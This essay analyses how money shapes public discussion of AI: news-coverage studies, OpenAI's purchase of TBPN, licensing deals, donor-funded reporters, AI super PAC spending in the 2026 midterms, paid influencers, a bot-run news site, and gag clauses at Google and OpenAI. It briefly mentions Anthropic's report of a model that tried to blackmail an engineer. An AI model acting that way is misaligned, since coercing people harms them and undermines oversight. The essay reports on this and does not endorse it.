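*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarize the harms in each article, and it found harms in 16,312. Of those, 50.6 percent reported what the researchers call societal risks, such as lost jobs and faked election news, and 32.9 percent reported legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks, which include human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental risks in 1.9 percent.

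That makes about 1,180 articles on existential risk, or less than 3 percent of the 42,853. GPT-4o made mistakes, and the researchers kept only the categories in which it identified at least 70 percent of the cases that human readers found. If it missed 30 percent of the articles on existential risk and had no false positives, the true share would be about 10 percent of the articles that reported harms.

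Kayser-Bril argued that talk of catastrophe makes discrimination look minor. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13 percent of these articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk, but he could still be right. An article about extinction may get the front page, and nobody knows how many articles about discrimination editors would have run without the extinction warnings. Still, most of the articles on harm were about present harms, which is some evidence against the claim that the warnings have pushed those harms out of the news.

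Coverage of AI risks varied somewhat with outlets' politics. Using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check, Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 9.1 percent of articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-biased ones. For environmental risks, the figures were 0.7 and 2.4 percent. If Tech Right investors, who tend to call fears of AI a panic, had much control over right-wing news, we would expect it to cover existential risks least. But these outlets come from many countries, and an article that mocks a warning may count as covering the risk.

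In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers compared six countries using another list of risks. Among articles that reported harms, the share on economic, social and environmental harm ranged from 25.1 percent in Israel to 44.6 percent in South Africa, with the United States at 37.3 percent. In the United States, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-biased outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-biased outlets.

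The articles themselves make the last result less surprising. Right-biased outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of color, and that ChatGPT's answers favored the left. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of color, and about police who wrongly arrested a woman eight months pregnant after face-recognition software identified her as a carjacking suspect. A researcher who counts topics has to put both kinds of complaint in the same category, so the count, like a count of employers, can hide a disagreement about what is wrong with AI.

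### Corporate capture in 100 news stories

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues used news stories as evidence of what companies do. They listed 27 "mechanisms" by which companies bend regulation or public debate in their favor, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and sponsoring research. They then read 100 news stories and marked 249 instances of these mechanisms.

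The number depends heavily on how Birhane and colleagues chose the 100 stories. They took 25 at random from a collection they had assembled of stories about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found these by searching for news on AI policy, keeping Reuters headlines with words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" or "regulat", and picking the ones that looked relevant. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. Choosing stories about regulation makes it more likely that a study will find many examples of capture. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs, although they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency.

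The labels were also hard to apply. Two readers labeled each story separately. Before discussing their choices, they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 stories, some but not all of the same ones for 44, and none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. The definition of capture is also broad. A company that ignores privacy law counts as practicing capture, even if it has influenced no regulator. The claim that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 stories, counts as a narrative that rationalizes capture, even though a particular rule might do so.

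Public summaries can easily omit these limits. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* described all 100 stories as coverage of four global events and did not mention that 25 came from the researchers' own collection.

Birhane's laboratory receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation, one of the foundations behind Humanity AI, and from other charities interested in how technology affects society. The paper names these funders, and anyone can check the labels against the Reuters stories.

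Birhane and colleagues found some form of capture in 64 of the 75 Reuters stories. They could find it only because Reuters, at least, had reported the lobbying, the lawsuits and the officials with shares in companies.

### Who testified in the Senate

Lawmakers also choose whom to listen to. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes the 15 hours of testimony and reports that industry representatives made up ten of the sixteen participants. But the paper's own list has 21 witnesses, eight listed only as technology industry and three as technology industry plus something else. Industry's share is therefore 38 percent if we count only the first group and 52 percent if we count both. It reaches 62 percent, about the same as ten in sixteen, only if we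 add two people who had left the industry.

The broad definition also includes people who make each of the three kinds of claim. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has long doubted what companies say their models can do.

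Leach argues that senators picked up three ideas from industry: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. Senators sometimes dropped the qualifications. Altman admitted that OpenAI's systems could not yet help with cancer or climate change, but at the next hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

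Another of Leach's examples is weaker. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally's testimony. Some of the enthusiasm also came from outside companies. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the pause letter, estimated that AI able to match people would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. So the senators might have heard much the same about AI's benefits from a panel without executives.

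The witnesses at one hearing on the future of journalism were a journalism professor, the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast and the heads of two media trade associations. News companies were there as an industry with its own interests. AI companies now pay some news companies and own at least one.

### An AI company buys a talk show

In April 2026 OpenAI bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live three-hour weekday show on which John Coogan and Jordi Hays talk about technology and interview executives. OpenAI (2026) promised that the show would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. The company also put the show under Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, and said the team would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing outside the show.

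The promise of independence doesn't remove the conflict of interest this second job creates. Someone who helps OpenAI explain itself has a reason to be careful about what he says about it on air, even if nobody tells him to. Coogan would also have had a reason to be friendly before the acquisition, since Altman had invested in his first company and had known him for about 13 years, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*.

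Neither side disclosed what OpenAI paid for the show TBPN. Axios reported that TBPN had expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and had hoped to triple that in 2026, but that it would wind down its advertising business under OpenAI. Investors had just valued OpenAI at $852 billion. If the show raised that value by even 0.001 percent, the gain would be about $8.5 million, more than the advertising revenue TBPN expected for 2025. OpenAI therefore has more reason to care what the show's viewers think of AI than whether the show makes money.

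Altman said he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on the company, and Coogan pointed out that nobody can check in advance what they say on live television. The hosts may well stay as tough on the company as they were before. Viewers also know who owns the show, whereas readers of the crypto site The Block did not know about its chief executive's loans.

The guest list is a better place to look for the effect of the purchase. Axios doubted whether the show could still book executives from OpenAI's competitors. If those executives stop coming, viewers will hear less from Google and Anthropic, even if the hosts are as fair as before and OpenAI never asked for the change. TBPN was still a daily live show in November 2026, according to Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026), which advises publicists on pitching to it, so anyone can compare the guests from the months before and after the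 purchase to see whether the competitors left.

### Licensing deals and owners

AI companies increasingly pay news organizations for their articles, because they need text to train models and to answer questions about current events. OpenAI signed agreements with News Corp and The Atlantic in 2024, but the New York Times sued OpenAI instead. In *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?*, Katz (October 2026) described a deal that lets Google pay to train AI on CNN's content, and asked whether it might hurt CNN more than the money would help.

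Licensing content to an AI company gives a publisher a financial stake in AI, but the size of the incentive depends on the contract. A contract up for renewal next year gives an editor a reason to go easy on the company, especially if the outlet is losing money, whereas a fee already received does not. A lawsuit creates the opposite incentive, since the publisher gains if judges and the public think badly of AI companies. Readers of a story about OpenAI should therefore know whether the newspaper has a licensing deal with the company or is suing it.

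The people who sign such deals usually don't edit the stories, but the two roles can overlap. In *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* (Tani, 2026), Semafor reported that an AI podcast by Nicholas Thompson, the magazine's chief executive, had caused friction there. The podcast gave him an editorial role as well as a business one.

Some newsroom owners have far more at stake in AI than any license is worth. Jeff Bezos bought The Washington Post in 2013. He founded Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. David Ellison runs Skydance, which now controls CBS News and CNN. His father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which supplies computing power to OpenAI.

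David Ellison has given an assurance that the company will leave editorial matters to the people who run the two newsrooms (Knapp, 2026, *David Ellison Insists Corporate Will Stay Out of Editorial Decisions*). He would probably have said this whatever he intended, so it is weak evidence of his plans. As part of a settlement with 12 state attorneys general, he has also promised to appoint an independent five-person board to oversee the company's news operations (The A.V. Club, *Ellison insists CNN will remain independent, just like CBS*). The board could protect editorial independence more than his assurance does if its members can publish what they find and he can't dismiss them.

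Owners, licensing deals and grants can also expose a newsroom to conflicting interests, as at Time. Marc Benioff, who bought the magazine in 2018, runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic. Time has also licensed its archive to OpenAI. Tani reported in the story about OpenAI's complaint that, over several years, Time has had four reporters on its staff from the Tarbell Center, whose donors worry about AI.

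### Reporters on a donor's payroll

The Tarbell Center, which started in 2022, pays early-career reporters to spend several months covering AI in an established newsroom. It has sent them to Time, NBC, Bloomberg, The Verge, The Information and the Los Angeles Times. Its donors include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, whose part in the NBC story led OpenAI to complain.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, answered that the center keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its reporters' work and "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He added that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the reporters take their instructions from the newsrooms' own editors. Coefficient Giving said it is not involved in coverage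 decisions. OpenAI declined to comment.

Crosson is right that OpenAI had not disputed the facts. But a firewall only stops a donor from giving orders, and a donor can affect the news in other ways. Tarbell chooses whom to pay, and its mission includes holding AI companies to account. If a newsroom has two reporters on AI and Tarbell sends a third, someone Tarbell selected produces roughly a third of the newsroom's AI coverage. Holman and Bruner described the same kind of selection in medicine.

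Tani offers some evidence on the other side, writing that Tarbell's reporters have produced stories favorable to AI as well as stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic carries some weight because Coefficient Giving has ties to the company. But Tani did not count the stories, and his employer, Semafor, had tried the program and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the reporter's work. Tani asked an expert on media ethics in nonprofits to comment, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

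Tani thinks that, at a time when few people trust the media, editors should hesitate to take in reporters paid by an outside group with a viewpoint. The same argument applies to OpenAI's $25 million in cash for American newsrooms. OpenAI's gifts might affect coverage less if they pay for local reporting or software instead of reporters who cover AI, but the recipients would still have a reason not to offend the donor. Newsrooms could disclose both kinds of money whenever they write about OpenAI, instead of waiting for a complaint.

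### Whether the money changed the coverage

The counts of sources and subjects don't show whether money changes coverage, because none of them compares an outlet's coverage before and after a deal or grant. The Times is suing AI companies and CNN has a licensing deal with one, but a difference in how they write about AI could come from the money, their audiences or their editors.

Licensing deals allow a better test because publishers signed them on different dates. A researcher could take an outlet's stories about OpenAI from the year before and the year after its deal, remove the names and dates, and ask readers to judge how critical each story is. The researcher could then compare the results with the outlet's stories about an AI company it has no deal with, since AI news in general may have become more or less favorable over the same period.

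Suppose a deal reduces the share of critical stories about OpenAI from 40 percent to 30 percent, a large effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, a researcher would need about 350 stories from before the deal and 350 from after. A big newspaper might publish that many, but most outlets would not, so the researcher would have to combine several that had signed similar deals. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many stories. A small but real influence could therefore go unnoticed for years, and an editor could sincerely deny it.

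Tarbell's program is easier to study because its reporters work alongside others in the same newsroom, under the same editors. If they write more critically about AI companies than their colleagues do, the newsroom's politics would not explain the difference. Either the grant or Tarbell's choice of reporters still could, so a researcher would also want to read what the reporters wrote before the fellowship.

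### Company announcements and readers' taste for alarm

Even without deals or grants, newsroom practices might bias coverage of AI. Nielsen thinks coverage is mostly too friendly, because reporters follow the industry's announcements and take its claims at face value. Many people in technology think it is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work Nielsen describes, has documented what she calls an "AI panic", in which journalists emphasize claims about extinction because frightening stories attract readers.

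The 2019 interviews support both explanations. Some British journalists regularly wrote stories from press releases, and several at tabloids and online outlets had to meet traffic targets, which pushed them toward topics they knew would draw readers. A press release about a new product usually leads to a cheerful article, while a reporter with a traffic target to meet may prefer a frightening one.

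If announcements matter more, most coverage should be positive and about companies, as the British and Canadian researchers and most of the studies in Brause's review found. If readers' appetite for alarm matters more, extinction should be a common topic, especially in outlets that depend on traffic. Allaham and colleagues' global sample is a fairly good place to check, because they could not collect paywalled articles and their sample therefore leans toward free outlets, many of which depend on advertising. Even so, only a small minority of the articles were about existential risk. Alarm may matter more in headlines. Early research on British headlines about generative AI, which Nielsen also cites, found that they alternated between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. If so, people who read only the headlines would get a more frightening picture than people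 who read the articles.

This evidence is getting old. Barakat's sample ends in March 2024 and Allaham's in October 2024. In December 2025, Tani wrote that negative portrayals of the AI industry had become common in the media, and that OpenAI and its allies were trying to make coverage more favorable. He didn't count articles, but if he is right, the mostly positive coverage of earlier years is a poor guide to what people read now.

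The two explanations are also harder to separate than they were in 2018, because some of the most alarming stories now come from the companies. A reporter who writes up Anthropic's account of a model that tried to blackmail an engineer is both following a company's announcement and frightening readers. If researchers find that coverage has become more alarming since 2024, they will need to trace where each story began before concluding that reporters have become less dependent on the industry.

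## Spending on elections, advertising and online creators

A company or donor can also reach the public without going through journalists, by buying advertisements or paying someone with a large following to make a video. Election spending is the best documented kind, because super PACs have to report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

### Who paid for each side

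Leading the Future, the main industry network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, as much as the Brockmans gave together, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It backs Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission.

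The Leading the Future network has announced more money than its filings show. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put Leading the Future's own total at just over $75 million. The difference may have been pledges, or money for affiliates that do not have to name their donors.

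Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, also has one super PAC for each party. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Anthropic researchers. Anthropic's own $40 million went to an affiliated nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company prohibited spending its money on elections. This condition may limit election spending less than it seems to, because a group that planned to spend half of $10 million from other donors on issue advertising can now use Anthropic's money for the advertising and put the whole $10 million into campaigns.

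Two smaller super PACs are allied with Public First. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, funds one. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street fund the other.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for this spending range from $11.71 million to $250 million, and they can all be right. The highest, from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), includes $170 million spent by the crypto industry. The remaining amount for AI, about $80 million, is close to the $79 million that Stan reports for AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races.

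The $72.3 million in Gage's guide comes from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. It covers independent expenditures reported by November 6, meaning payments for advertising and similar work for or against a particular candidate. Sledge's $50.7 million covers only the primaries and only the two largest networks. The nonprofit OpenSecrets had counted $43.3 million in congressional races by early summer, according to WYSU (2026). Its count excluded state races, such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future helped fund a super PAC supporting Byron Donalds.

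The date of a spending count can change which side appears to be ahead. In April, Transformer's tracker showed $8.15 million from industry groups and $3.56 million from groups that want stricter rules, a ratio of more than two to one. By November, the industry groups had spent $27.9 million and their opponents $44.4 million.

Spending figures vary by source, even for a single race. Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records for Leading the Future's support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, but $4.8 million in press reports.

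### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that the state enacted in December 2025. He then ran for Congress in a heavily Democratic Manhattan district, where the June primary would in effect choose the winner. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him.

Sledge found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, which was 42 percent of their spending on primaries. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, used a wider count that included $19 million in support for Bores. According to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), that $19 million came from three super PACs. By either count, his supporters far outspent his opponents.

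Bores came a close second. Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, helped by $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. Unlike Bores, he also supports a moratorium on data centers, according to a news story reposted by the advocacy group Encode. Leading the Future therefore spent $8 million helping to elect someone who may be worse for the industry.

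The network's reaction was muted. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes the network's co-founder Josh Vlasto as saying it would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The network was founded to resist strict rules, but by then its opponents could have used the same language.

Bores, who lost, said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's reporting. His claim is plausible because the money turned a local primary into national news, but he had reason to want it to be true, and nobody has measured the effect. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg, found that AI had gained more in importance to voters than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

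To test Bores's claim, a pollster would have had to ask voters about AI before and after the campaign, both in his Manhattan district and in a similar one outside New York's television market. If the share who cared about AI had risen from 10 to 20 percent in his district and from 10 to 15 percent in the other, the pollster could attribute about five points of the rise to the campaign. But the pollster still could not say whether the attacks on Bores or the much larger sums spent supporting him had caused those five points.

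### What the ads talked about

A super PAC can help a candidate win without telling voters anything about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $747,000 through late February on Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress, nearly half of all ad spending on his behalf in the primary. Its ad presented him as a Trump conservative and did not explicitly mention AI, just as Fairshake's 2024 ads against Katie Porter made no argument about crypto. Gober won the nomination, so the donors may have gained a vote in Congress.

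Consultants trying to win a Republican primary usually talk about President Trump instead of AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) reports that figure for broadcast ads in House and Senate races from January 2025 to June 2026.

A few ads made a case about AI. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group allied with Leading the Future, promoted the technology and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group spent $81,000 on the Kansas Senate race, according to White, and the candidate it backed lost.

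Far more voters will have heard about data centers. NPR counted 62 campaign ads mentioning them in June and about 164 in August (MPR News, 2026). In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Andrews's ads accused Graham of caring more about promoting the president's data center than about the cost of living in the state. These ads were related to AI, but a voter could agree with them completely and have no opinion about extinction or what AI might do for medicine.

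### The November results

White listed twelve competitive general-election races that were called by the morning after the vote and in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent money. The candidates these groups favored lost nine and won two. In the twelfth race, in North Carolina, AI groups backed opposite sides. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of these races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

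Most of that money came from crypto. Leading the Future and the Alliance for a Better Future backed candidates in six of the races on White's list and lost all six. They also lost Montana's first district, which was called later. Leading the Future's one win outside safe seats was in Florida, where the Democrat Jared Moskowitz beat a Republican whom Public First had supported. Public First did better overall. Gage names nine of its general-election candidates, and five of them won.

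These records show little about the money's effect, because party predicts nearly all of the results. Eleven of White's twelve races were between a Democrat and a Republican, and the Democrat won all eleven. The twelfth was in Nebraska, where the Republican senator Pete Ricketts beat an independent. All four Democrats on Gage's list for Public First won, and four of the five Republicans lost.

The networks' earlier wins are no better as evidence. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries and one had lost, according to a CNBC story posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Public First had won every race it had entered except Bores's. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win anyway.

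Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were "AI boosters" on its own scorecard. To tell whether their views on AI contributed to their defeat, we would need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. If that share was also about 87 percent, the figure is no evidence that those views hurt them.

Leading the Future mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centers. Leading the Future did not give its reasons, and it may have been saving money. It finished with more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. But within the industry, Sam Altman agreed with the critics, saying in October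 that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

### How much voters cared

Polls seem to disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI ranked last among the reasons for people's votes in his post-election survey, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an NBC poll in October, 3 percent called AI data centers the country's most important issue. But when NBC's exit poll asked voters about AI and data centers, 56 percent called them a crucial or major factor in their choice.

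The pollsters asked different questions, so a voter worried about electricity bills can call the cost of living the most important issue and also tell an exit pollster that data centers were a major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this argument and adds that higher electricity prices are voters' main worry about data centers. People also readily say yes to an issue the pollster has just named. The 1 percent probably understates how much people cared, and the 56 percent probably overstates how many votes the issue moved. Most Republicans in the exit polls did not want a data center near them, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but they still voted mostly for Republicans.

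Voters expressed a much clearer view when they could vote on data centers alone. Local ballots in ten states included 41 measures on data centers, and opponents of development won 40 of them. Fairshake-style spending on candidates reveals little about this opinion, because voters also consider a candidate's party and positions on other issues.

None of these questions was about catastrophe, but there may be a connection. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had added to people's anxieties. His view somewhat supports Gavin Baker's complaint that Amodei was feeding the opposition to data centers, but it is one observer's impression.

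### Paid creators on both sides

Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, pays for persuasion that isn't tied to a candidate. It had about $50 million when it announced a campaign in favor of data centers, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. That is more than the $27.9 million the industry's super PACs spent on candidates, and their totals don't have to include any of it.

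Some of the group's money has gone to influencers. WIRED's Taylor Lorenz learned of the campaign when a marketing agency, SM4, invited her to take part. Agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China's progress in AI. The sample messages included the line "China is trying really hard to beat the US in AI" and a claim that China might get the personal data of the speaker's children.

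Two creators who make videos about family life, one of them with 412,000 Instagram followers, posted about the importance of building AI in America. They labeled the posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, excerpts Lorenz's article. It calls the posts "undisclosed influencer ads", although Lorenz found that they were labeled as ads.

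Groups that warn about AI also pay online creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes ControlAI, a British nonprofit whose own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, Hank Green's YouTube science program, got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

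Build American AI's $50 million would cover the institute's $100,000 monthly budget for more than 40 years. That monthly budget would pay for 20 videos at the price Build American AI's agencies offered. We can't tell which side reached people more cheaply, because ControlAI has reported its views but not what it paid for them, and the total audience for Build American AI's influencer videos is unknown. For ordinary online ads, Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that Build American AI had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on 10 to 12 million views, or about five cents each. A $5,000 influencer video would match that price if 100,000 people watched it.

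The sponsors also asked creators for different things. Build American AI supplied lines for them to say. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley for experienced creators, required 60 percent of their content to be about AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as extinction. Green, whom ControlAI paid, told the Inquirer that he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". A creator reading Build American AI's script probably could not have expressed similar doubt about the threat from China.

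ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute discussed their sponsorship openly with a reporter, and Green answered questions about his. This is better than leaving followers to guess, but it matters more to viewers that the video itself names the sponsor. The Inquirer did not check whether the 30 projects named their sponsors. They should be held to the same standard as the posts about China.

Creators have their own reasons to choose alarming material, whoever funds them. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, said his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then got 10 million views. The new title had some basis, since he had found the detail about murder in Anthropic's paper, but he chose it to attract viewers.

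View counts also don't show how many people were persuaded. If 2 percent of the *SciShow* episode's 1.8 million views changed someone's mind, ControlAI persuaded 36,000 people, but the view count would be the same if none did. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI.

Groups without rich donors may find it harder to be heard. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit for AI fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer that money for the two opposing camps has polarized the field and undermined civil rights policy.

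### A news site staffed by bots

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus and wanted a comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the full title of an article that supposedly had not been written yet, and Chen offered only a written interview with loaded questions. Calvin sent the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies.

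In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that Chen did not exist and that software had written the email. Tom's Hardware reported that the site had published 94 articles since late December, nearly all of them machine-written. Some attacked critics of the AI industry. Johnston also found links to Targeted Victory, a public relations firm, and wrote that "OpenAI's super PAC", meaning Leading the Future, appeared to be funding the site.

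The evidence that bots ran the site is stronger than the evidence about who paid for it. An AI detector can misjudge one article, but it is unlikely to be wrong about most of 94 articles. Linking the site to OpenAI takes further steps, from the site to the firm, from the firm to Leading the Future, and from Leading the Future to OpenAI, which the network says has never given it money. Landymore, who covered the story for the website Futurism, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial. OpenAI had not answered his questions about them by the time he published. The Tech Oversight Project was less careful, stating as fact in a press release a few weeks later that Leading the Future was behind the site.

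If Johnston is right about the money, the site is a worse case than TBPN or the Tarbell fellowships. Viewers can find out that OpenAI owns TBPN, and a Tarbell reporter is a real person with an editor. Calvin could not identify the sponsor, and the reporter he dealt with was not a real person.

### Where the filings stop

Campaign filings may not reveal payments to a site like this. Bot Mutiny reports that most of Leading the Future's spending in 2026 went through two new Delaware companies. American Mission paid one of them $17.4 million for work ranging from ad production to consulting, and Think Big paid the other about $21 million. The filings show those payments but not whom the companies paid in turn. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC in May that this breaks the disclosure rules. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The FEC does not have enough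 commissioners to act on the complaint.

The filings are the best evidence of who tried to influence the election, but they do not record how voters reacted. Build American AI cites a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer found that the group had gathered most of them through its online ads, at roughly a dollar each. Some of the ads asked people to help "beat China", and one said only that Congress must act now, so a person who wanted strict rules could have signed up.

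Voters may not be the main audience. Kovacevich thinks super PACs are partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to know that anyone who pushes for AI rules without the industry's input will become a target. If a state legislator decided not to introduce a bill after watching Bores lose, that decision would not show up in any filing or exit poll. The signal did not stop Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill and who won his race for the state Senate. A researcher could look for legislators who were deterred by counting how many AI bills those planning to run for Congress introduced before and after June 2026, compared with colleagues who had no such plans.

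## Case reports of limits on what insiders and critics can say

Advertisers and paid creators add voices to the debate about AI, but employers can silence people. Nearly all the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that build them. In several cases, people have faced consequences from an employer or its lawyers for speaking about AI, and we usually know because they decided to talk about what happened.

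### Google's ethics researchers

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, finished a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. They wrote that the models pick up prejudices from their training text, use a great deal of energy, and produce prose so fluent that readers imagine the models understand it. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

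Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't tell her. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had allowed one day for internal review instead of two weeks. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at such short notice. Any reviewer might object that a paper ignored recent work, but would normally ask the authors to add the missing references.

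The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, partly because of the dispute. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest. Google fired Gebru's co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved files out of the company. It also promised to simplify its reviews.

That December, Reuters reported that Google had begun telling researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before working on "sensitive topics", such as software that analyzes faces or sorts people by race or political affiliation. A manager who reviewed a paper on recommendation algorithms told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Such requests probably affect what the public reads more than firings do, because most authors can change a few paragraphs and keep their jobs.

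### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, and he refused to sign. He said his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

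After Vox published the terms, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company papers, with Altman's signature on them, that gave the company the power to cancel shares. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his money, and in June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff take their concerns to boards, regulators and the public.

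Altman's defense that the company never took shares back is weaker than it sounds. A company doesn't need to carry out a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it, so we would expect the same record if the clause had worked. The case is also unusually well documented, because anyone can read the contract without relying on either side's memory.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work, were still at OpenAI. He thought the others had given up one by one. If the old agreement had still applied to the roughly 14 who left, and one in ten had refused to sign, the public could have heard criticism from only one or two of them.

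Kokotajlo's willingness to lose the money may have made him more believable, and experimenters have tested this possibility. He has since become a prominent forecaster of fast AI progress, so his reputation is now at stake too.

### OpenAI's economists

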